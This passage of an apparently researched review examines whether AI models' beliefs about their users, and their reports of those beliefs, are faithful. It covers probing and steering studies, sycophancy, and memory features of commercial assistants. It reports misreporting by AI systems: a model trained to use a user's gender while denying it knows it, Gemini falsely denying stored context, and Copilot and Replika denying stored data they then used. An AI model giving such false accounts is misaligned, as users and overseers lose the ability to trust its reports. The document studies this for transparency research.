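Suppose the activations were only two numbers, h = (2, 1), with v = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0. The weighted sum is 1.1, which the probe converts to a 75% chance that Ruth is short of money. Steering with N = 2 changes the activations to (3.6, 0) and raises the estimate to 95%. The estimate had to rise because the researcher pushed the activations in the direction that the probe measures. The evidence must therefore come from behaviour, such as whether the agent now books the Alba more often.

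### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought these methods to ordinary users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, to classify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because they had no suitable collection of real conversations, they generated 13,900 by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. To take a reading, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its end. The probes classified 94 to 98% of the held-out conversations correctly.

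They also trained a separate set of probes for steering, using the activations at the end of the user's message. They wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then steered the model in opposite directions and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 judged correctly for 93 to 100% of the questions with the steering probes and 80 to 93% with the reading probes, even though the reading probes were slightly more accurate classifiers. The direction that best predicts an attribute is therefore not always the one that most affects behaviour.

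In one test, the researchers asked the model how to get to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available. If Ruth's agent did this, she would take the claim for a fact about airlines and would have no reason to ask what the agent had inferred about her income.

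The dashboard, TalkTuner, shows the four readings beside the chat, each with a confidence level. A user can pin an attribute, which steers the model and regenerates its answer. Pinning changes the activations that produce the next reply, whereas Ruth's edit to her profile page changed only the description.

Chen and colleagues had 19 people use the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the readings matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

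These percentages measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a reading is faithful. One man noticed that the dashboard labelled him a woman while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although the reading got his gender wrong, it correctly showed what was shaping the advice. The researchers saw this happen several times. The same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status towards low, and got an eight-day trip. Participants strongly wanted to see the user model, although five found it uncomfortable. Most participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

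### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's accuracy means little until one knows how well the text alone predicts the same thing. Garg trained classifiers on the conversations that the dashboard team released. The classifiers used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, and no language model.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Wording alone |
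|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Every reading probe performed within the margin of error of the wording classifier. The classifiers performed as well (91 to 98%) when they were given only the user's side of the conversation.

The role-play instructions explain much of this, because they required the models to write conversations that reflected the attribute. If a model playing a poor user writes about overdrafts and bus fares, a program that counts words can detect that. Classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations did worse on Llama-2-Chat's, with 76 to 90% accuracy, so they relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the text.

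To put a probe's score in context, Garg calculates

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the accuracy from wording alone and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy, here set to 1. The share is 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education. With so little room above the floor, a difference of a point or two can swing the result, so the direct comparison in the table is more reliable. Other probes pass the same test easily. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where wording alone did no better than chance.

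Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the model has a user model, but they don't show that it lacks one either. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes did more than pick up the raw text, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. That argument is much weaker once a word counter reaches the same accuracy. The objection doesn't apply to the steering results, because counting words cannot explain why steering removed a flight from an answer. But those results show the effect of pushing the activations hard in one direction, and the model's unaltered state may have had much less effect.

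### Stereotypes and stated identities

This objection is weaker when a probe is trained on different text from the text it is later applied to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes only on short introductions in which a user either stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. They then applied the probes to 14,000 scripted conversations with three open models, in which the user went on to ask about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically linked to a group. A classifier based only on word counts from the introductions would have learned little about the topics that came up later, such as miso soup.

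The probe for Gemma, a model from Google, classed users who had stated no race as Asian in 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% on neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Their other responses sometimes revealed the guess. After one conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

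The direct answers were not necessarily false, because an answer that names no group may be a refusal or a request for clarification. The readings may also be misleading. Activations after a chat about miso soup may point towards "Asian" because the food is associated with Asia, even if the model has concluded nothing about the user. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" for no obvious reason. The festival story is stronger evidence because the model had to supply the user's culture itself.

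Stating their identity at the start reduced the effect of stereotypes about users but did not always remove it. Llama's probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. For Gemma, the stereotyped group outweighed the stated one in several cases, including those of white and non-binary users. If beliefs about money work the same way, Ruth could tell her agent that her employer pays for everything, and a few weeks of chat about cheap lunches might still shift its belief about her back towards "short of money".

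Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by steering the model towards the identity the user had stated. The stated group then became the model's most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations. When the user had stated no identity, the researchers steered the model towards "no information", which mostly failed. Answers to indirect questions even mentioned the stereotyped group more often. Replacing a guess was easier than removing it, which is a problem for a user who wants the agent to hold no view of her finances.

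### Asking a model what its user is looking for

An agent needs to work out what a user wants, as well as facts such as age and income. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) directly studied what models assume users want. Someone who asks "did I do something wrong?" may want an honest verdict or comfort. The researchers suspected that models affirm people too readily because they assume that people want comfort.

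Models were asked in two ways to state their assumptions just before replying to the user. The open-ended prompt told the model to infer its three most likely "mental models" of the user and give each a name, a description and a probability. When one user admitted to parking in spaces reserved for other shoppers and asked whether this was so bad, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being annoyed at exclusive parking, 0.3 to seeking justification and 0.2 to rebelling against norms. Across the sets of personal questions, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16% of responses.

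The structured prompts had the model give scores from 0 to 1, each with an explanation. Between them they covered nine assumptions:

- whether the user was seeking emotional support, companionship, belonging, information, practical help, validation or objectivity
- whether the user was right
- whether the user knew more about the situation than the model did

Human annotators also scored 90 of the messages. The largest models agreed with them moderately, at about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests the stated assumptions were plausible, but it doesn't test whether they drove the replies.

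#### The correlation with validating replies

The more strongly a model represented its user as seeking emotional support, the more emotionally validating its reply tended to be (average correlation 0.62). Representing the user as right correlated at 0.47 with accepting the user's framing of the problem.

A correlation like this could arise even if the assumption did not affect the reply. A distressed message can prompt both a high score for emotional support and a warm reply. The model also writes its scores immediately before the reply, so it may be making the reply consistent with them. Cheng and colleagues found that asking for the scores could make replies more sycophantic.

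#### What the probes predicted

The researchers next trained 63 probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe accounts for, averaged 0.64 for the larger model and 0.50 for the smaller one. Emotional support was the easiest to predict, with an R² of 0.91 for the larger model and 0.77 for the smaller one.

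Many of those scores came from a different model from the one being probed. For example, one probe predicted Gemini's scores from Llama's activations. Llama's activations cannot contain Gemini's assumptions, so that probe must have relied on features of the message that also influenced Gemini. Probes of the larger Llama worked best with that model's own scores, but only by a small margin. Probes of the smaller Llama worked better with the larger model's scores than with the smaller model's own. These results show little sign of self-knowledge by the outsider standard that Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

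Garg's objection about wording also applies here, since people in distress use distressed words. Two checks weaken the objection. First, probes trained on a single set of advice questions worked almost as well on the other sets. Second, when the researchers added a sentence telling the model to assume that the user was or was not seeking something, all but two probes shifted as expected. However, an explicit instruction is much easier to detect than an unspoken assumption.

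#### What steering changed

Steering gave better evidence that the model's assumptions about the user influence its replies. When the researchers strengthened assumptions such as that the user was seeking validation or emotional support, replies became more validating for all but three of the probes. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less accepting of the user's framing. Within the range tested, steering these assumptions lowered a measure of overall reply quality by about 10% at most, whereas steering directly against sycophancy could cut it by more than half. The effects on factual errors were weak.

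Cheng and colleagues predicted that a model would be less sycophantic if it assumed that the user wanted objectivity. Steering the model toward that assumption instead made its replies more hedged and indirect, for all but one probe. The researchers suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore blunter. They then left objectivity out of the group of assumptions expected to reduce sycophancy, which makes the group's results look more consistent with the original prediction than they were. If Ruth read "wants objective advice" on a dashboard, she would expect a straight answer but might get a vaguer one.

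The researchers also asked the steered models to state their assumptions again. The stated scores shifted significantly in the expected direction for 17 of the 27 probes on the larger model and 15 of the 36 on the smaller one. The paper describes the expected shift as a negative correlation, but positive steering is supposed to strengthen an assumption, so the sign is unclear. For the other probes, changing the model's internal state did not reliably produce the expected change in its stated assumptions.

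That may look like unfaithfulness only because the probe's direction does not represent the assumption. Cheng and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a unique internal assumption. Some other factor may cause the effects, or the direction may capture features of language that tend to accompany the assumption. If steering only made the model write more warmly, its replies would become more validating without any change in its view of the user or its report of that view.

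#### What people expect from an AI

In a survey from the same study that concerns accuracy, participants read questions that people might ask and chose what kind of support was involved. For questions written to seek validation implicitly, 94% of answers named reassurance or emotional support when the question was addressed to another person, compared with 58% when it was addressed to an AI. For posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models learn from conversations between people and fail to adjust for what people want from an AI.

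The two groups answered different questions. One imagined asking an AI and said what support they would expect, while the other said what the asker was seeking. People may want comfort from an AI without expecting to get it. In a further task with more closely matched wording, annotators also expected more information and practical help from an AI, which supports the conclusion. Even so, more than half of the answers about an AI named reassurance or emotional support, so a model that assumes people asking such questions want these will often be right.

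### When the stated belief stops predicting the reply

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tried the same prompts on models they had trained to hold different views of people. They fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI assistants. The articles covered the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one version most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The other two versions described people who pursued their own legitimate goals or just wanted to finish the task.

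On 300 requests for advice, the original model's stated belief had a correlation of 0.31 with how validating its reply was. In three of the trained copies, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.35. In the copy trained on exploitative users, it was near zero (−0.02), while the belief that the user was right had a correlation of 0.35 with validation. This does not exactly repeat the 0.62 result. Kumar and colleagues describe a structured prompt with four beliefs, which include seeking validation but not seeking emotional support.

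The copy trained on exploitative users also described people differently. When one person did not feel like helping their husband negotiate the price of a car repair, the original model described them as feeling unappreciated, while the copy described them as using the task for "emotional leverage". The copy tended to describe users as wanting validation rather than objectivity, yet its replies were the least sycophantic of all.

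The model's stated beliefs may still have been faithful. Someone who thinks you are fishing for praise may decide not to give you any. How a belief affects behaviour depends on the model's aims, so a missing correlation with behaviour doesn't prove the belief is absent or the report is false. Ruth's agent could correctly report that she wants a quiet room and still book a noisy one because it gives more weight to something else.

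### A model that uses what it denies knowing

In the studies described so far, nobody knew for certain what the model believed about its user. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) removed that uncertainty with a model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it. This one gives answers that suit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers also made a version for male users.

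Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman. No example included the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. They also trained the model to deny knowing this, and added a larger set of unrelated conversations, which kept the training from leaving unrealistically obvious traces. On new questions where the right answer depended on gender, the model did about as well as an ordinary Gemma that had been told the gender, while an ordinary Gemma without that information did little better than chance. When asked, the trained model replied that it had no information about the user's gender and could not determine it from the conversation.

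An agent could treat Ruth's income the same way, booking cheap hotels while denying that it knows what she earns. The experiment shows that training can make a model use knowledge it denies having, but not that ordinary training does. In thought injection, the hidden reason was written in the model's reasoning, whereas here the knowledge was in the weights and did not appear in any text.

Cywiński and colleagues then had a smaller language model act as an auditor and guess the user's gender. It often succeeded, and with the most effective methods it was right more than 90% of the time. Readings of the audited model's internals also helped, but less. Some pointed to both genders at once. During a denial, the signal could be missing, because a model can refuse to answer without drawing on the information it is withholding. Finding no sign of Ruth's income while her agent denies knowing it would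 therefore not show that the denial is true. It would be better to take the reading while the agent is choosing the hotel.

The auditor's task was easy in one respect, because it knew that the secret was the user's gender and that there were only two options. Nobody would tell an auditor of Ruth's agent to look for "pays more when told that rooms are running out". Cywiński and colleagues add that secrets which emerge over long and complex training may be more spread out inside a model and harder to read.

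### What agreement or conflict can prove

Suppose a probe indicates that Ruth's agent represents her as short of money, and the agent also says that she is. If a note in the prompt contains those words, this agreement proves very little. The probe can detect the words and the agent can repeat them even if the note had no effect on the booking. Agreement is stronger evidence when the belief appears nowhere in the text, but even then it shows only that the model has the information.

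Suppose the probe gives the same reading, but the agent says it has no view of her finances. The probe may have picked up talk about overdrafts, the information may be present but unused, or the agent may have learned to decline all questions about money. The agent's account of the booking is unfaithful only if the information affected its choice, and the conflict between the reading and the agent's answer isn't enough to show that it did.

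To test whether a belief about money affected the booking, a researcher could steer the model's activations along the probe's direction while the agent books, until the reading falls to the level of a typical user. If the agent then switches from the Alba to the Miramar, something along that direction had been keeping it on the Alba, and an explanation that mentions only walking omits a cause. To check that this cause is a belief about money, the researcher could push equally hard in unrelated directions, and could also delete any note about money to see whether that has the same effect. If the agent still books the Alba after the original steering, the result is less informative, because the model may hold the same belief in another form that the probe missed.

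It would be most reassuring if the booking and the account changed together, since that would suggest both depend on the same internal state. Ruth cannot run this test, and outside researchers can run it only on models whose weights are public. Cheng and colleagues could ask GPT-4o and Gemini what they assumed about a user, but could not look inside either model to check.

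## What deployed assistants store about users and what they tell them

Outside researchers who study commercial assistants have to rely on data that users donate, files that some products leave open to inspection, and the assistants' own answers about what they remember. These sources show what a product stores and displays, but rarely what caused a particular reply.

### Where content drops out of view

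Suppose Ruth tells a commercial assistant about her declined card. Several steps lie between that message and the answer she gets when she later asks why it booked the Alba:

1. The product saves the conversation in her history.
2. It writes a note, such as "short of money", into a separate memory.
3. It condenses its notes into a summary.
4. When she asks for a hotel, it puts a selection of notes, old messages and other data into the model's prompt, along with the developer's instructions.
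5. The model books the hotel and writes a reply.
6. If she asks, it describes her or explains the booking.

Products arrange these steps differently. At Google, the fourth step can use much more than saved notes. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a person's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude more than the model can read at once, so the system selects what seems relevant to each request. An old email from Ruth's bank could influence one booking without ever appearing in a profile.

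An assistant may not show users some of the information it has about them, for four reasons. Company policy may exclude a whole category, such as health. The developer's instructions may tell the model not to mention something. A summary may have no room for it. Or the model may leave it out to be polite, for example by not mentioning a user's money troubles when recommending a hotel.

A profile page that omits information isn't necessarily sanitized. If a policy keeps Ruth's finances out of the notes, and the product has no other record of them, the assistant can't use them and her profile page is accurate without them. To show that a page is sanitized, a researcher needs to see both the page and the material that reaches the model, but outsiders usually see only one of them.

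### What ChatGPT writes down

Much of the evidence about stored notes concerns ChatGPT, partly because its data exports contain these notes. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports finding no comparable memory field in exports from Claude or Gemini.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT saves notes with an internal tool, and the exported histories record each use of it. They contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

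Users had asked for only 84 of these entries, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows when information might be useful later. The researchers detected requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The terms they list are English, but 48 of the 80 people lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. The true share of unrequested entries could be somewhat below 96%, but it would still be a majority.

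About 52% of the entries ChatGPT stored contained psychological information. Much of it was less intrusive than that label suggests, because the category covers desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs and several other mental states. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, so about 38% of all entries concerned what the user wanted. One entry recorded that a man had a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life, a note that an assistant could apply to almost any request.

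The study also shows that a policy of leaving out sensitive information can fail. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asks. But 7% of the entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. Storing this information against the policy is bad for privacy, but users may at least be able to find it in memory.

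#### What "84% grounded" means

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. The figure comes from a measure of word overlap:

overlap = (words in the entry that also appear in the user's text) / (words in the entry)

The average was 47% when the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it, and 63% when they used all the user's messages in that conversation. It reached 84% when they added the user's past conversations and earlier memory entries. Some of this rise is to be expected, since a longer text will match more words by chance. Including earlier memories also allows an entry to count as grounded because it repeats another entry.

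A second measure, which is easier to interpret, is whether each entry followed from the user's history. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One entry rated weakly supported said that a user liked Nirvana, which ChatGPT had recorded after the user asked for similar bands. Most people would probably make the same guess. GPT-4o also rated some entries low because it couldn't see files that users had uploaded. The entries therefore seem to be a fairly good record of what users told ChatGPT.

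Dash and colleagues call this a faithful representation of the conversations, but the faithfulness that matters to Ruth concerns how entries affected later replies, and the study looked only at where entries came from. Suppose ChatGPT has stored two entries about her. The first, "short of money this month", is almost word for word what she wrote, but the assistant never uses it. ChatGPT guessed the second, "prefers quick decisions", from her short messages, and shows her one hotel instead of three because of it. The first entry would score far higher on grounding, although only the second affected what she saw.

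### The effect of having a profile at all

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared replies with and without information about the user. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending about 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as too agreeable if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

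Models answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile that a model had distilled from that history.

| Model | Too agreeable with no context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
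| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a condensed profile had a much larger effect on agreement than the conversations it came from. There is little evidence that this happened because the profile told the model more clearly what the user was like. In the two models the researchers checked, a better understanding of the student's personality was not associated with significantly more agreement. ChatGPT-generated conversations about general facts and writing tasks, with no information about any student, also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. Jain told Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

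The result may have another explanation, because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply and the raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence agreement more than the information about the user does.

If they are right, a user could read every line of her profile without learning how it affects the assistant's answers to her. Ruth's profile might describe her as a consultant who likes old buildings and travels often, but she couldn't learn from it that the assistant had become less willing to tell her she was wrong. Deleting a single line wouldn't expose the effect either, because the effect would come from the instruction that accompanies the whole profile. A faithful account would have to mention that instruction, which no profile page in these studies displays.

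The study can't show whether commercial assistants behave this way, because companies don't offer their memory features through the interfaces researchers use for experiments. Jain and colleagues instead built profiles with a simple method of their own. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not show the effect, which suggests that it is avoidable.

### Asking in general and asking item by item

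Users can check what an assistant has stored about them by opening its memory page or asking it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how complete the information from these two sources is. They invented two people with about 83 attributes each, from diet to medical history, and chose unusual values that a model was unlikely to guess. Posing as these people, they chatted with free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026. In the main condition, they revealed the attributes in ordinary conversation and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

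They then deleted the chat histories but kept the saved memory. To look for the attributes, they opened each assistant's memory page if it had one, asked the assistant "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name.

| Assistant | On the memory page | In reply to the general question | In reply to item-by-item questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
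| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

The last column follows from the gaps that Jarin and colleagues report. On average, the memory pages listed 20.7% of the attributes and the detailed questions recovered 41.9%, so the pages showed about half as much. Jarin and colleagues describe this as visible memory showing about 20% less than the assistants store, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

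The products differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude's page listed as many attributes as the detailed questions recovered, but Claude mentioned few of them when asked a general question. Gemini and Copilot users could find out what was stored about them only by asking.

Much of the gap may come from summarizing. An assistant with 59 pieces of information about someone probably wouldn't list them all in reply to a casual question, and neither would a person. Incomplete deletion may explain some of the rest, because part of what looks like a hidden profile may be left over from deleted conversations. 48 hours after the researchers deleted both chats and saved memory, ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of its replies to the item-by-item questions, compared with 35.0% before they deleted the saved memory. Copilot's rate fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%. Ruth can't see the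 information in either case, but the designers would have to fix a different part of the product.

A few of the results resemble denial more than brevity. Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked for it, then revealed it in response to a differently worded request. With all its memory in place, Replika gave none of the user's health attributes when the researchers asked for them by name, but supplied them every time a task required them. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately trained this pattern into a model, which used its user's gender while denying that it knew it.

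As far as is known, nobody trained these products to do that, and the mismatch may come from how an assistant looks up stored notes. It retrieves those that seem relevant to the request, so a task about diet may bring up a diagnosis that a direct question doesn't. The reply "I don't have that" could then be a true report of what the lookup returned. Jarin and colleagues wrote tasks that needed the attribute, so their results show that the assistant could use it, but not that it affects replies to other requests. Two invented people on free accounts are also a small sample of how these products treat their users.

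### Gemini and the tool it wasn't supposed to mention

The best-known case of an assistant denying access to information it had just used comes from a single conversation in November 2025. In *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, JakaJancar describes asking Gemini a basic programming question. Gemini ended an otherwise unremarkable answer by mentioning that it knew the developer had used a tool called Alembic. When the developer asked about this, Gemini denied having access to such personal information. The developer then opened the reasoning displayed under "Show thinking".

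The site frontpage reproduces a Hacker News discussion of the case in which one commenter quotes a line of that reasoning. Gemini had written that it "cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence", and had decided to acknowledge only information from the current conversation, which fits the definition of concealment. Several commenters pointed out that a reasoning trace is imperfect evidence of what a model is doing. But the denial was false regardless of the trace, because Gemini had already mentioned Alembic.

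In the same discussion, the developer added that the accusation of a cover-up referred to Gemini's behaviour in that conversation, not to Google. Some commenters called the behaviour a bug. Others guessed that Google had told the model not to talk about its stored context, either to keep replies sounding natural or to avoid bringing up a user's suicidal thoughts while a friend was looking at the screen. One suggested that the instruction might allow the model to mention this context only if the user raised it first. The developer had asked about the previous answer without using the right term, so the model might have treated the subject as off limits.

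On that reading, a rule meant to keep the assistant from being tactless in ordinary replies also applied when someone sincerely asked how it knew something, so it gave a false denial. Google's stated aim is different. Venkatachary writes that Gemini tries to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data, such as health, but will discuss the data if the user asks. An instruction has to distinguish ordinary replies from answers to sincere questions, and slightly careless wording will fail to do that.

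Another commenter claimed to have extracted the hidden text that Gemini receives about its user. By this account, the text began with raw messages from recent conversations, which the model must never quote, followed by a list of facts, each marked as prohibited or not. The next passage discarded the prohibited facts, including conversations about mental health, and the last part was a cleaned-up version that the model was allowed to use in its replies. A request to forget something appeared to add a note telling the model to refuse the topic, without removing the old material.

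If this account is right, the prompt contained both the full profile and the sanitized one, and only an instruction kept the model from using the full one. Models can't be relied on to ignore text in their prompts, so a fact left out of the sanitized profile could still influence a reply that never mentions it. But the evidence is weak, because the commenter could not repeat the extraction a few hours later and conceded that the model might have invented some of the text.

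It is also unclear from this case whether Alembic affected the advice. Gemini may have written the same answer it would have given anyone and then added a remark about the tool. It gave a false account of the information it had, either by lying or by malfunctioning, but nobody has shown that it misreported why it gave that answer.

### Muse and the instruction about forgetting

Outsiders can read the instructions for Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, because each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer, whose files the user can browse and export. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) drew on these files and found that Muse updates its pages about the user, and about people the user knows, every hour. Meta instructs Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which of its prompts work best on them. The instructions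 include the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM", which shows the kind of note Meta wants but not that Muse has written it about a real person.

This resembles the note missing from Ruth's imaginary profile page, which would say that she pays more when told that rooms are running out. Such a note is awkward for a company to display because it describes how to influence the user rather than how to serve her. Yet Meta lets users see it. One of its engineers wrote publicly that the company wants people to be able to read the files Muse writes as it works out how to serve them. A spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings, and said that users control their Muse and can tell it to forget specific things.

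When a user asks Muse to forget something, the message where she first mentioned it may stay in the chat. According to TIME, Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out or present the message as something it failed to erase. This is an explicit instruction to omit a fact about a user's data, though the fact concerns what the product retains, not why the agent made a choice. Meta may also have wanted to spare users a confusing disclaimer about a message they can still see by scrolling up. It is unclear from the instructions whether Muse keeps using that message, or how often it follows the instruction.

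Open files help only people who read them, and TIME doubts that most users know about them. Most will ask Muse instead. A reporter did so for Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, and Muse replied with a short list that included her job, where she lived, and her three children in a "soccer family". She thought the list was short because she had given Muse little access to her accounts. Muse's instructions also require it to leave a gap in a person's page rather than invent a detail, so the page itself may have been short. But a longer file could have produced the same answer. Comparing Muse's answers with its files across many users would directly measure how much the answers leave out, and Meta's openness makes this comparison possible.

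### A summary that users can edit

In November 2026, Google began offering Gemini users a page called Memory summary. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that Gemini lists the major details it has learned about a user, sorted into categories such as career and interests. Users can rewrite or delete any line, and the page keeps a history of changes. This is an improvement over Jarin and colleagues' tests a few months earlier, in which Gemini displayed no stored attributes.

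The title of Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* overstates what a summary can show. A summary of major details omits minor ones, and a detail the model treats as minor may still determine a booking. The reporter for TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* assumed that Gemini held much more than the page showed. The page also listed some of the reporter's experiments with Gemini as real interests. Displaying this inaccuracy was useful because the reporter could see and correct it.

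The effect of a correction is less clear. An edit changes the summary, but the conversation that led to the deleted line remains until the user deletes it separately. Turning memory off stops Gemini from learning new facts but leaves the old ones in place. Venkatachary, writing ten months before the page appeared, acknowledged that Gemini sometimes misses corrections. In his example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and Gemini recommends a steakhouse a week later. Ruth could likewise edit her summary and still have to check her next few bookings to see whether the change worked.

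Google has also tried marking individual replies. Gemini usually lists "Your saved info" among the sources below an answer that uses facts the user asked it to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini may display this label incorrectly. Even a correct label would show Ruth only that Gemini had used her saved information, not which line affected the answer or how.

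### The same gap in advertising

Advertisers were profiling people long before assistants had memories, and researchers found similar gaps between the profile users could see and the one in use. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues sent automated browsers to websites about substance abuse, then checked the ads Google showed and its Ad Settings page, where users could view the interests Google had inferred about them. The visits changed the ads but not the page, so a person looking at the page would have seen no sign that the visits were affecting their ads.

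Three years later, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues studied Facebook's answers to the question "Why am I seeing this?" They placed ads themselves, so they knew which attributes they had targeted. Facebook's explanations named at most one of those attributes, apparently the most common one. If an ad targeted people with both a common interest and a rare one, the explanation would cite the common one, which was true but told the user less about why they in particular had seen the ad.

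Both studies had an advantage that auditors of assistants lack. Datta and colleagues could compare large numbers of fresh browsers that differed only in the sites they had visited, and Andreou and colleagues knew the advertiser's real criteria because they were the advertiser. An assistant has no list of targeting criteria to compare its explanation with, so the rates found in advertising should not be applied to assistants. The studies do show that large companies have operated incomplete profile pages for years and that users could not tell.

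### Why the cause and the rate stay unknown

None of this evidence shows how often deployed assistants misreport their reasons. The Gemini case came to light because the model mentioned a stored fact and the product displayed its reasoning. If the model had used the fact without mentioning it, the developer would have had nothing to ask about. Public reports therefore over-represent obvious failures, and they don't count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Jarin and colleagues report rates only for how much of a stored profile users can see. Estimating how often explanations are unfaithful would require a large sample of replies whose real causes are known.

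It is hard to establish from outside what caused even one reply. If Ruth's assistant booked the Alba 60% of the time with the note about money and 40% without it, she would need nearly 100 bookings under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. By then the product would have saved about 200 requests for a hotel in Lisbon, which could affect the next one. She also couldn't be sure that deleting the note had removed the information, because ChatGPT and Copilot still had information after Jarin and colleagues had deleted everything.

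Fresh accounts would solve the first of these problems but would not contain a year of her messages and emails. The company could run the test properly by using copies of her account that differ in one note, with the same version of the model and the same instructions. Outsiders don't have these copies, and a company may change its model or instructions between one booking and the next without telling anyone.

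## Studies of whether users can recognise an unfaithful account

Psychological studies since the 1940s have found that people very readily accept descriptions of themselves as accurate. This matters because outsiders can't rerun a commercial assistant's bookings with one note changed, so they may ask the user instead. Ruth knows herself better than any auditor does, but if she reads "enjoys walking, likes old buildings" on her profile page and thinks "yes, that's me", she and the company may take this as a sign that the agent works from an honest picture of her.

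### One sketch for thirty-nine students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) had 39 of his psychology students fill in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he gave each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical and consisted of 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

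The students rated how well the sketch captured their personality, from 0 to 5. The average was about 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4. The class rated the questionnaire just as highly. The most critical student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

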